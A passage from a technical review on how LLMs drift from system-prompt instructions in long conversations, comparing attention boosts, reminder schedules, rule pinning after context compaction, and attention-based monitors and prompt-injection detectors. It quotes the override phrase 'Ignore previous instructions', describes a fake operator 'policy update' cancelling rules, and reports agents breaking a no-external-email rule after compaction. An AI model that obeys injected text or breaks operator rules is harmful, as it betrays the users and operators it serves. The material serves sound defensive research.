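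INSTABOOST could use the same rearrangement directly because its factors are fixed. Split-softmax and Spotlight require π first. Ordinary attention can also compute π if each value vector has an extra entry, set to 1 for prompt tokens and 0 for all others.

The need for access to the model's internals is harder to get around. A developer using a model through a commercial API can repeat the system prompt but cannot change attention logits or value vectors, so only the company that runs the model, or someone with an open-weight model, can use a boost.

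Boosts also have less attention to act on in newer architectures. In the Qwen3.5 models that Zhang and colleagues studied, only every fourth layer uses softmax attention, so split-softmax would not affect the attention in the other three quarters. With sliding-window attention, the system prompt's share of attention is zero once it has left the window, so multiplying that share has no effect. With sparse attention, boosting the attention heads can't help an instruction that the indexer has not selected. A boost might still work through the remaining layers, but none of the tests of these four boosts used such a model.

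### How far the tests reach

Split-softmax and the log-length boost have each been tested in eight-round conversations, Spotlight in five-round conversations, and INSTABOOST only on single queries. The SEKA tests include inputs of 30 passages, but each input ends in one question, so the tests measure whether a model can find a fact, not whether it keeps following a rule. Nobody has yet reported testing a boost over a long agent run or over 50 rounds, the length at which compliance had dropped substantially in tests by Robinette and colleagues and on the SEQUOR benchmark.

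*DIAL* (2026) tests a different technique over ten turns, and its results suggest what longer tests of attention boosts might find. It adds a learned adjustment to the hidden state at every token, so the strength of the intervention does not depend on attention to an earlier instruction. With the adjustment, the score for expressing the requested concept fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. With an ordinary instruction in the first turn, the score was 0.14 by turn 10, about the same as with no instruction.

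The adjustment's effect lasted much better than the instruction's, but it also shrank by about 40%, even though the adjustment's strength stayed constant. Dilution of the instruction cannot explain that loss, so something else in the growing conversation, perhaps the accumulated text itself, was returning the model to its usual behaviour. It would probably weaken the effect of an attention boost too.

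## Repeating the instruction later in the context

In re-injection, the software repeats the instruction, or inserts a reminder of it, later in the context. Unlike an attention boost, this needs no access to the model's internals.

Repeating the instruction adds instruction tokens, which raises the instruction's total share of attention. It also puts a copy closer to the reply. In an ordinary softmax layer, dilution depends on how many tokens compete, not on how far away they are, so closeness matters mainly in sliding-window layers, when the original prompt has left the window, and in linear-attention layers, when the running state has lost much of the early text. Finally, a reminder is a recent cue, usually phrased as a command, that interrupts a run of replies the model might otherwise imitate.

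Because a reminder changes several things at once, its success does not show that attention decay caused the drift. Suppose a chatbot told to use French slips into English because it is copying its own English replies. A reminder would probably bring it back to French even if the system prompt's share of attention had never fallen. To separate the explanations, a researcher could put ten copies of the instruction at the start of the context, which adds instruction tokens without placing them closer to the reply or providing a fresh cue. The researcher could also insert a late message of the same form that does not mention the instruction.

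### The arithmetic of repetition

Take a 500-token system prompt and repeat it after every 5,000 tokens of conversation. Suppose every copy has the same logit advantage, d, over the other text. Just before each repetition, the context holds m copies and 5,000·m other tokens, and m cancels:

π = 500·m·e^d / (500·m·e^d + 5,000·m) = e^d / (e^d + 10)

Here π counts the attention to all the copies together.

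| Logit advantage d | Share after 5,000 tokens | After 100,000, no repetition | After 100,000, with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.5% | 9% |
| ln 10 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| ln 100 | 91% | 33% | 91% |

Repetition holds the share at the level it had reached just before the first repetition, but does not return it to its starting level. Each new copy also makes less difference than the one before. With d = 0, the first repetition raises the share from 9.1% to 16.7%, but the twentieth raises it only from 9.1% to 9.5%.

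The copies take up 500 of every 5,500 tokens, or 9% of the context. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, the 19 extra copies come to 9,500 tokens. Repeating the prompt twice as often would raise the minimum share of attention to 17% for a head with d = 0, but the copies would then also take up 17% of the context. A head with no preference for the prompt attends to it in proportion to its length, so the copies get a larger share of attention than of context only in heads that already favour the prompt. A 50-token reminder on the original schedule would use only 1% of the context.

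In a sliding-window layer, the spacing between copies of the prompt matters more than the total number of copies. If the window is 4,096 tokens and a copy appears every 5,000 tokens, no part of the prompt is in the window for about the last 900 tokens before each repetition.

### Reminders at fixed turns

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders in the same two tasks they had used to measure drift. In τ-Bench, where the tested model plays the customer, they restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. They again measured the divergence from GPT-4.1 and had another model rate how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal. The figures are averages over all turns, including those before the first reminder.

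| Model | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Rating out of 5 without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the ratings rose by 16% to 27%. For most models, divergence dropped immediately after a reminder, but in some cases it rose again in later turns. The paper also reports a reduction of up to 30% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, based on a second set of figures on a different scale, and does not reconcile the two sets.

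In the rewriting task, the reminders came at turns 3 and 6. The estimated equilibrium, the level at which divergence should settle, fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1. It rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

The figure of 17.6 is also not an equilibrium in the usual sense. With reminders, the line fitted to LLaMA-3.1-8B has a = 42.9 and b = −2.44, which gives

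D(t+1) = 42.9 − 1.44 × D(t)

If the divergence starts 1 point above 17.6, this equation predicts that it will be 1.4 points below in the next round and 2.1 points above in the one after that. The swings keep growing, so the divergence would not settle at 17.6. The reminders probably distort the fit, because they lower the divergence in two rounds while the equation fits one straight line to all rounds. The τ-Bench averages are better evidence that reminders help, though they show a modest effect.

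### Safe turn depth

The abstract of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* states that re-injecting rules before a model's "safe turn depth" restores compliance. However, the study did not test this, since each agent read the rules only once. Gamage derives the recommendation from the decline in compliance.

Safe turn depth is the turn at which compliance with a rule falls below 50%. Gamage estimates it by drawing a straight line between the last tested turn with compliance above 50% and the first with compliance below it. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 53% of trials at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, so its safe turn depth is 10.6. Qwen 3.5's is 7.1. Gamage therefore recommends repeating the rules at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen.

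These intervals are not reliable guidance for developers, because a model breaks the rule half the time at its "safe" depth. The 95% interval for Mistral also runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, most of the range tested.

Another problem is that Gamage defines safe turn depth for agents that have the 20 cloud-computing tools, but Qwen's 7.1 matches only the trials without them. With the tools, Qwen complied in only 10% of trials at turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late. The paper lists Nemotron 120B's safe turn depth as more than 25 because its compliance did not cross 50% in a steady decline, but with the tools its compliance never exceeded 43%.

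How long a reminder would work is also uncertain. In the SEQUOR benchmark, compliance recovered after a new instruction but then tended to fade faster than it had at first. If Mistral uses bullet points partly because its earlier replies did, those replies could still influence it after the reminder, since they remain in the context.

### Fixed schedules and triggered reminders

A reminder can come at regular intervals or only when the model shows signs of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares these schedules in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling score means the symptoms described in the system prompt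 are disappearing from the student's behaviour.

On the fixed schedule, reminders followed turns 8, 16 and 24. On the triggered schedule, the software checked the score every four turns from turn 8 to turn 24 and sent a reminder if the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its level at turn 4. The reminder was either the full persona prompt or a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. In another triggered condition, a separate monitor model compared the current ratings with those from turn 4 and wrote a short instruction about which behaviours to correct.

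| Reminder | Schedule | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.5 | 7.6 | none |
| Two sentences | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full prompt | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full prompt | triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Written by the monitor | triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

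The triggered schedule was not measurably better than the fixed one, although it usually sent more reminders. Its median was four for the full prompt and five for the two sentences, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A trigger can act only after drift has happened, and here the scores fell so quickly that it went off at most checks. Where drift is rare, a trigger might send fewer reminders than a fixed schedule.

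Adding reminders to the fixed schedule made little difference. In separate runs with five reminders instead of three, the average loss per check fell from 2.66 to 2.40 points for the two-sentence version and from 2.19 to 2.12 for the full prompt.

The software deleted each reminder after one reply. This uses almost none of the context, but the benefit did not last. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over the four-turn stretches without a reminder and barely changed over those with one. The stretches without a reminder include the steep fall at the start, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Still, the difference suggests that temporary reminders are needed for nearly every reply.

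A reminder in every round greatly reduced the decline in Venkateswaran and Contractor's five-round dialogues. These reminders add few tokens when there are only five short instructions, but repeating a long system prompt would add several thousand tokens per round.

### Full text, short reminder or new wording

In the ADHD test, repeating the full prompt slowed the decline by 0.28 points per check more than the two-sentence reminder did. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the strong and mild versions of the persona. For the mild version, the two-sentence reminder had no significant effect. The reminder does not describe the persona, so the model still has to get the description from the original prompt, and a mild persona may be harder to maintain.

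The monitor's instructions worked far better than either, but they did more than repeat the prompt. They specified which symptoms the model was underplaying and how to show them in the current conversation. The monitor also received ratings on the same questionnaire items that determined the final score, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the instructions to those items. Because the researchers did not test monitor-written instructions on a fixed schedule, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

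Even so, the result counts against attention decay as the main cause of this drift. The monitor intervened a median of three times per conversation, and each reminder was deleted after one reply. For most replies, the original prompt shared the context with about as much text as in the conversations without reminders, yet the decline nearly stopped. A deleted reminder could have had a lasting effect only through the replies it produced, which stayed in the context as examples.

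Another possible reminder is to ask the model to restate its rules. This would put a fresh copy of them in the context, but the models in Kruthof's study broke constraints that they could restate correctly.

### Placebo reminders

A reminder that leaves out the instruction can show how much of the benefit of repeating it comes from the fresh cue. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *ContextEcho*, using recorded coding-agent sessions. After a long session, a model that would normally say it has no preferences may instead name a favourite programming language. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 questions about itself at various points in ten sessions, and a judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely its answers matched the usual cautious assistant's.

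An inserted exchange of about 78 tokens preceded some of the questions. It reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a one-line answer to a coding request. The placebo exchanges had the same four-message structure but concerned unit conversions, headings for notes or numbered lists.

| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
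| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with a demonstration | 2.91 |
| Reminder twice, at the start and just before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos, which didn't mention preferences, produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement from the real reminder. On tasks with a strict output format, such as a YAML file with its keys in a fixed order, the placebo did about as well as the reminder. The model passed 82% of these tasks with nothing inserted, 90% after the reminder and 89% after the unit-conversion placebo. Any short, tidy exchange seems to interrupt patterns that build up over a long session, so a study that compares a reminder only with no reminder will overestimate the effect of repeating the instruction.

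After 100 messages, the real reminder's effect on the questions about the model was still near the maximum, and repeating the reminder every 30 messages added little. Unlike the reminders in the ADHD test, it stayed in the context. The effect of restating the session's original goal faded towards zero. This is a poor test of durability, because a goal such as fixing a program has nothing to do with whether the model claims to have preferences.

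Length and position mattered less than content. A 30-token version of the reminder reached the top score on three of four Claude models, and a 200-token version did about as well as the standard one. Putting the statement about being an assistant in the system prompt instead of a recent message lowered the scores by 0.15 to 0.43 points. Some of that gap may come from the demonstration, which only the recent message included.

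These results apply to re-injection only by analogy. The reminder describes behaviour the model learned in training, so in most sessions it was probably a new instruction rather than a repeat of one already in the context.

### Instructions lost in a summary

Re-injection has a clear advantage over an attention boost when compaction has removed the instruction, because a boost only raises the weights of tokens still in the context. Re-injection can restore the instruction in full if the software kept a copy elsewhere.

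In *Governance Decay*, Chen gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the full context. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials overall, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it in 59%. DeepSeek broke the rule in only 37% of trials when it had never received the rule, so a summary that omitted the rule led to more violations than never giving the rule at all. Chen suggests that such a summary makes the pending task look routine.

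The cause is much easier to establish here than for drift in an uncompacted context. For five of the original models, Chen used another model to check whether each summary had preserved the rule, including in trials with hostile text meant to get it removed. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 trials where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Chen also edited summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

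The model that writes the summary can affect compliance more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the proportion of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

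Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the history and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and took about 47 tokens each time. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was somewhere in the full context.

However, later text can contradict a pinned rule. Violations rose to 17% when a recent message, falsely presented as a policy update from the operator, cancelled the pinned rules. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced violations to 10%.

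### How many rules survive

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, counted how many safety rules remain after compaction. They used the compaction command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 configuration files that developers had written for coding agents. Each round halved the length. Although the model was told to keep every safety rule verbatim, only 53% of the rules remained after the first round and 10% after five.

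Each later round kept about two thirds of the remaining rules, a larger share than the first round kept, perhaps because the rules that survive one summary are more prominent. If every round had removed the same proportion as the first, only 4% of the rules would have been left after five rounds. The researchers cut every summary to its token limit before counting, so some of the missing rules may have been in the part they cut off.

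These figures probably overstate the danger for the files themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads most of its startup content after compaction, including the main instruction file in a project's root folder. Anthropic lists one exception, the short descriptions of skills the agent could use. Rules that load only when the agent opens a particular file or folder become part of the message history, and compaction summarises them with the rest. The documentation advises developers to use the main file for any rule that must persist. The survival figures are a better guide to rules that reach an agent during the conversation, from a user or a tool.

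To re-inject those rules, the software must first recognise them. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that labels each line of an agent's instructions by type and copies the safety rules unchanged. After five rounds, 96% of the rules remained. But when the researchers rewrote safety rules as plain statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of them. When they instead asked it whether removing the line could make some action unsafe, it recognised 90%.

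Losing a rule also does not always change what the agent does. In 200 medical scenarios, Sonnet's summaries preserved 81% of the safety information, while the labelling system preserved 95.5%. The agent made the right decision in 92.5% of cases with Sonnet's summaries and 97% with the labelling system. The agent can presumably fill in some of the lost warnings from its medical training, but not a company's spending limit or one patient's allergy.

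## Attention weights as a warning of drift

Reminders take up context, and boosting attention to the system prompt makes the model somewhat less capable, so a developer may want to use them only when a model is about to drift. Checking replies with a second model detects drift only after it has begun. Attention weights could in principle give an earlier signal with less computation, because the model already computes them before it writes each word. If the system prompt's share of attention fell shortly before each lapse, software could track the share and send a reminder in time.

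### Building a monitor

Suppose a developer wants a warning for the chatbot that must always reply in French. A monitor could work like this:

1. In test conversations, find the attention heads whose attention to the instruction differs most between replies that obey it and replies that don't.
2. Mark only the tokens of "Always reply in French", leaving out the rest of the system prompt and the first token, which may be an attention sink.
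3. Just before the model writes the first word of each reply, add up the weights on the marked tokens in each chosen head and average over those heads.
4. Set the threshold so that only 5% of obedient replies in the test conversations score below it.
5. Record the score for every reply, and raise an alarm when it is below the threshold.

A shift in attention is more useful as a warning if it appears before the model starts writing in English. Once the model has written three English words, those words may be what shifts its attention, and a language detector would find them with less computation.

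*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* describes a complete monitor that uses attention to the prompt. At every token it computes

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

Here A is the share of attention on the start of the prompt, averaged over the heads of the last layer. E measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next token lies outside a normal range, and D measures how far the hidden state has moved from that of the last prompt token. Both range from 0 to 1. The alarm turns on when the index reaches 0.50 and turns off only when it drops to 0.40, so that small fluctuations don't keep switching it. With this rule, the alarm switched about 1.5 times per text instead of about 20.

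That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the index averaged between 0.81 and 0.83 on the three sets of test questions, far above the alarm's threshold. The alarm probably came on within the first few tokens of a typical text and stayed on.

The attention term also did badly by itself at picking out the most repetitive quarter of the texts that the model wrote. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The full index scored 0.976, uncertainty alone 0.954, hidden-state distance alone 0.929 and attention alone 0.307. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the model usually gave the prompt more attention in the repetitive texts than in the others. Attention still has the largest weight in the index, on the grounds that it best reflects instruction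 following, but the test did not measure instruction following. The paper describes the index as a detector of long generated text, not of instruction drift, and no text in the test was longer than 120 tokens.

### What a useful warning must do

An attention monitor needs to pass three tests before a developer can rely on it:

- **Equal length:** it separates obedient runs from drifting ones that are just as long.
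- **Lead time:** its score changes before the model's behaviour does, early enough for a reminder to help.
- **Transfer:** it works for system prompts and models that played no part in choosing its heads and threshold.

One experiment could cover the first two. A researcher would run a conversation with the same scripted user messages a few hundred times, with different random choices, so that the lengths are similar. Some runs would first break the rule in round 20, and others would still obey it. If the monitor works, its scores should differ between the two groups before the model replies in round 20, and ideally in round 19 as well. The researcher should also check that the monitor beats two readily available predictors, the number of tokens so far and whether the previous reply obeyed the rule.

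Earlier warnings are usually less accurate. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) trains separate models to predict whether a dialogue or agent run will fail. A simple predictor raised its alarms early but was less accurate than a more elaborate one, which also estimated how much evidence of failure each turn contained. The paper calls the second predictor attention-based, referring to attention inside the predictor rather than in the model it monitors. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the number of turns of warning.

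### A token counter in disguise

The equal-length test is the hardest to pass because the prompt's share of attention falls as the conversation gets longer in every run, and drift is more common in later rounds. Any quantity that falls steadily will therefore appear to predict drift.

In a hypothetical test, 10 of 100 early replies break the rule, and 40 of 100 late replies do. A detector that only counts tokens, and so rates every late reply as riskier than every early one, would get an AUROC of 0.70. An attention score that fell with length and contained no other information would get the same result.

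The next example, also invented, compares two equally long runs with the same 200-token system prompt. The chosen heads normally give each prompt token ten times as much attention as each later token. In run A, the model follows the prompt throughout. In run B, the ratio falls from ten to five shortly before the 8,000-token mark, and the model then stops following the prompt.

| Later tokens | Expected share | Share in run A | Share in run B | Run B relative to expected |
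|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 20% | 20% | 11% | 0.56 |
| 18,000 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.53 |

An alarm that goes off when the attention share falls below 15% would work in run B, but it would also go off in run A after about 11,300 tokens, while the model is still following its instructions. Lowering the threshold to 8% would delay the false alarm in run A until 23,000 tokens, but it would also delay the alarm in run B until 11,500, well after the model has stopped following its instructions. Any fixed threshold eventually produces a false alarm if the model follows its instructions for long enough.

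The remedy is to compare the share with the one expected at the same length. Run A then stays at 1 while run B drops to about half. The dilution formula gives an equivalent score, the logit advantage d of the prompt tokens, where P is the length of the prompt and n the number of later tokens:

d = ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln n − ln P

In run A, d stays at 2.3, but in run B it falls to 1.6. That fall means the same at 8,000 tokens as at 18,000.

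Real heads follow the formula only roughly. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attention share swung about 30% above and below a smooth curve even though nothing had gone wrong, and a monitor should not flag such a swing as drift. It would be safer to measure the expected share in runs where the same model obeyed the system prompt, separately for each head and length, and to raise an alarm only when the share falls outside the normal range for those runs.

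Reading the attention weights is worthwhile only if they still predict drift after correction for the ordinary fall in the system prompt's share of attention as the conversation grows. If dilution itself weakens compliance, that fall is part of the risk, but a simple token counter already measures it.

The Fatigue Index has no such correction. In one test, *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* lengthened the context with neutral filler. With 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the first generated token. The attention term then contributes nearly its maximum of 0.40 regardless of what the model writes, so the other two terms need to add only 0.10 to trigger the alarm.

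The raw share of attention may also track drift poorly, since Dongre and colleagues concluded that drift levels off after a few rounds, while the share keeps falling. Some drift may not involve distance at all. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures in long agent runs. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the context, but attention no longer connects it with the object it concerns. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from later contexts, and errors build up even when every context is short and the goal is prominent. An attention monitor might catch binding drift but would be unlikely to catch commitment drift.

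### Attention to the prompt and the prompt's effect

Even a length-corrected share measures only where attention goes. To test whether it also tracks the prompt's effect, Xiang compared attention to the prompt with the decay of the prompt offset at several points in Pythia-160m's training. Attention predicted the decay only between about steps 512 and 1,000, or about 0.3% of the 143,000 training steps.

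They disagreed for different reasons before and after that stretch. In the untrained model, nearly all of the prompt's late effect in the deeper layers came through the relay, which the share doesn't include. Later in training, attention sinks distorted the weights. Excluding the first token would not have fully corrected this, because punctuation and other delimiters inside the prompt were also sinks.

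Attention to the prompt fell faster than the offset even in the first layer, where there are no relays. Over the last doubling of distance in Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention fell to 64% of its previous value, while the offset fell only to about 85%. Xiang infers that the value vectors contribute to the difference.

These comparisons used small models without chat training, and they measured a trace in the hidden state rather than obedience. They suggest that an average over all heads is a poor starting point for a monitor, but they do not rule out a monitor built on a few well-chosen heads.

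### The debate over attention as explanation

The debate over what attention weights reveal predates today's chatbots. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that processed a text word by word with a recurrent network, then used a single attention layer to classify it, for example as a positive or negative film review. Many papers had presented the words with the highest weights as the reason for the classification.

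Jain and Wallace checked two things that should be true if attention weights explain the output. First, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. The agreement was weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 for film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement. Second, different weights should lead to a different decision. In one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and produced practically the same output. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

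The weights correlated more strongly with a gradient-based measure of importance in simpler models whose word vectors had not already absorbed information from neighbouring words (0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent models). The problem in the recurrent models resembles the relay problem in transformers. When a vector already contains information from other words, the weight on it no longer shows which word the information came from.

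Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained model would produce the replacements. Even if several sets of weights lead to the same output, the set the model used can still be "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

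They proposed four tests, two of which are useful for thinking about monitors:

- **Is attention needed at all?** They trained models with the weights fixed to be equal for every word. On two sets of news texts, performance barely changed (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them), so those tasks could show nothing about attention. When the task was to tell from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient had been diagnosed with diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
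- **Do the weights contain information that another model can use?** They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently. On records of anaemia patients, however, the deliberately different weights worked just as well as the originals.

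Later work mostly refined these positions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites evidence that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight) ranks words by importance better than using the weight alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments, and analyzes the question mathematically.

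A monitor has to predict drift but doesn't have to explain it, so a falling share of attention to the system prompt could be a reliable warning even if it doesn't cause drift. But a signal with no causal connection to the failure is more likely to stop working when the model or the task changes, so the debate about causation matters for the transfer test.

### Weighting attention by the values

A large attention weight adds almost nothing to a head's output if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore proposed a corrected measure in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020), which multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector.

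Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector can remove much of the distortion that sinks cause. In an invented example, a sink has a weight of 0.50 and a value vector of length 0.1, while the words of an instruction have a combined weight of 0.05 and value vectors of length 4. The sink gets ten times as much attention, but its weighted contribution is 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the instruction.

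Norm-weighting still misses information relayed through other tokens, because it credits each contribution to the token that delivered it, not the token where the information began. It also ignores a vector's direction, so a long vector counts fully even if it has nothing to do with the choice between French and English. Xiang found that value-weighted attention predicted the decay of the prompt's effect only in the same short stretch of training as the raw weights. Norm-weighting can improve a monitor with little extra work, but it still needs the same validation.

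### Detecting injected instructions

The best evidence for attention monitors comes from a related problem, prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text the model has to process, such as an email that ends with "Ignore previous instructions" and a new command.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they gave a model the instruction to say a random word, followed by 30 harmless sentences, and then repeated the test with a simple attack added to each sentence. They kept a head only if

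(mean share, harmless) − 4 × (standard deviation, harmless) > (mean share, attacked) + 4 × (standard deviation, attacked)

The share is the attention from the last input token to the original instruction. A head qualifies only if the two groups are very far apart. The detector averages the share over the chosen heads to get the focus score, and rejects an input whose score is below a threshold.

On two sets of short texts, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models, which had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The choice of heads made a large difference. For Llama-3-8B on one of the sets, the AUROC was 0.986 with the 0.3% of heads (about three) that the rule kept, 0.821 with every head, and 0.869 with a stricter rule that kept about one head.

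Hung and colleagues also found that longer data lowers the focus score, but only slightly compared with the increase in length. The dilution formula suggests why the drop might be small for short texts but large for long ones. Suppose each token of a 20-token instruction gets as much attention in the chosen heads as 100 data tokens. The instruction then gets 95% of the attention when 100 tokens of data follow it and 80% with 500 tokens, but only 9% with 20,000.

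### The same detector on agent tasks

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this detector on agents and built a variant, AttnDA, which learns a separate weight for every head instead of averaging a few chosen heads. A head gets a large weight if its share of attention on the instruction differs a lot between clean and attacked inputs but varies little within each group. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five models.

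| Test | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on the same kind of data | AttnDA, trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Multi-step agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in bank records and workplace messages, the original detector did little better than chance. The inputs were much longer than the short texts, and the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

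There were other differences besides length. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the instruction more attention when an attack was present. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them. The pattern of head weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo also had almost nothing in common with the patterns from the other tests, so different heads evidently respond to an attack in an agent run than in a short text.

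Training on agent data raised AttnDA's score on AgentDojo to 0.94, but that test has only 51 samples, and the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00. When AttnDA was trained on one of the other tests, it scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from the system the monitor is meant to protect. AttnDA failed to transfer even though the attack was sudden and explicit, which should make it easier to detect than drift.

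Neither paper tests gradual drift. Both label each input by whether it contains an attack, not by whether the model obeyed it, but a drift monitor has to predict what the model will do. An injection also contains a rival instruction that can draw attention away, whereas a user who chats in English about trains hasn't given one. The experiment by Dabas and colleagues on stored memories is closer to the problem in one way, because it found a shift in attention between contexts of the same length. But it also compared contexts that the researchers had deliberately varied, rather than obedient and disobedient runs in the same context.

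### Hidden states and direct tests of behaviour

A monitor with access to attention weights usually has access to hidden states too, which include what arrives through the relay. Kawasaki and Lee trained a simple classifier on the hidden state of the last input token. It scored 0.87 to 0.99 on the kind of data it had trained on. On the other tests it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which a classifier can learn by mistake.

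Other designs fall between the two. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) separates correct from incorrect reasoning using the outputs of attention heads, which reflect the values as well as the weights. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) converts a model's internal activations into scores for behavioural traits and updates them after every turn, so users can see the model change. However, hidden-state measures also have a problem with length. For example, the distance used in the Fatigue Index grows slowly even when the output is stable.

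Testing behaviour directly avoids these problems and works with any model. Software can add a probe question to a copy of the conversation, as Li and colleagues did in their benchmark. Each check requires one extra reply, but it measures compliance itself rather than a proxy for it.

Monitoring behaviour can also give advance warning. *SafetyDrift* (2026) follows an agent's actions with a Markov model, which estimates the chance of a later violation from the agent's current state. On 72 recorded runs, it detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model acting as judge detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. *ATC* (2026) scores how far an agent's messages stray from its assigned role in a team of agents. The average score was 0.18 for turns that annotators marked as stable and 0.57 for those they marked as drifted.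 Neither method needs access to the model's internals.

False alarms would still be a problem where drift is rare. More than half of the *SafetyDrift* test runs contained a violation. If only 1 run in 100 did, the same error rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every real one. An attention monitor's share of false alarms would also rise as drift became rarer, and several recent models hardly drift in some tests.

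The share of attention that a head gives to a rule is informative only when the rule applies, because attention depends on the current query. If the system prompt requires an order number before any refund, a low share for that rule would be normal during a chat about delivery times. This limits the use of attention weights for rules that rarely apply, where an internal signal seems most useful because ordinary replies provide no evidence about them. To test the refund rule before someone asks for a refund, the software would have to add a refund request to a copy of the conversation, and it could then check the reply without measuring attention.

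### Getting hold of the weights

Hung and colleagues point out that outside developers can monitor attention in a closed model only if the provider releases the attention weights or a summary of them, such as the focus score.

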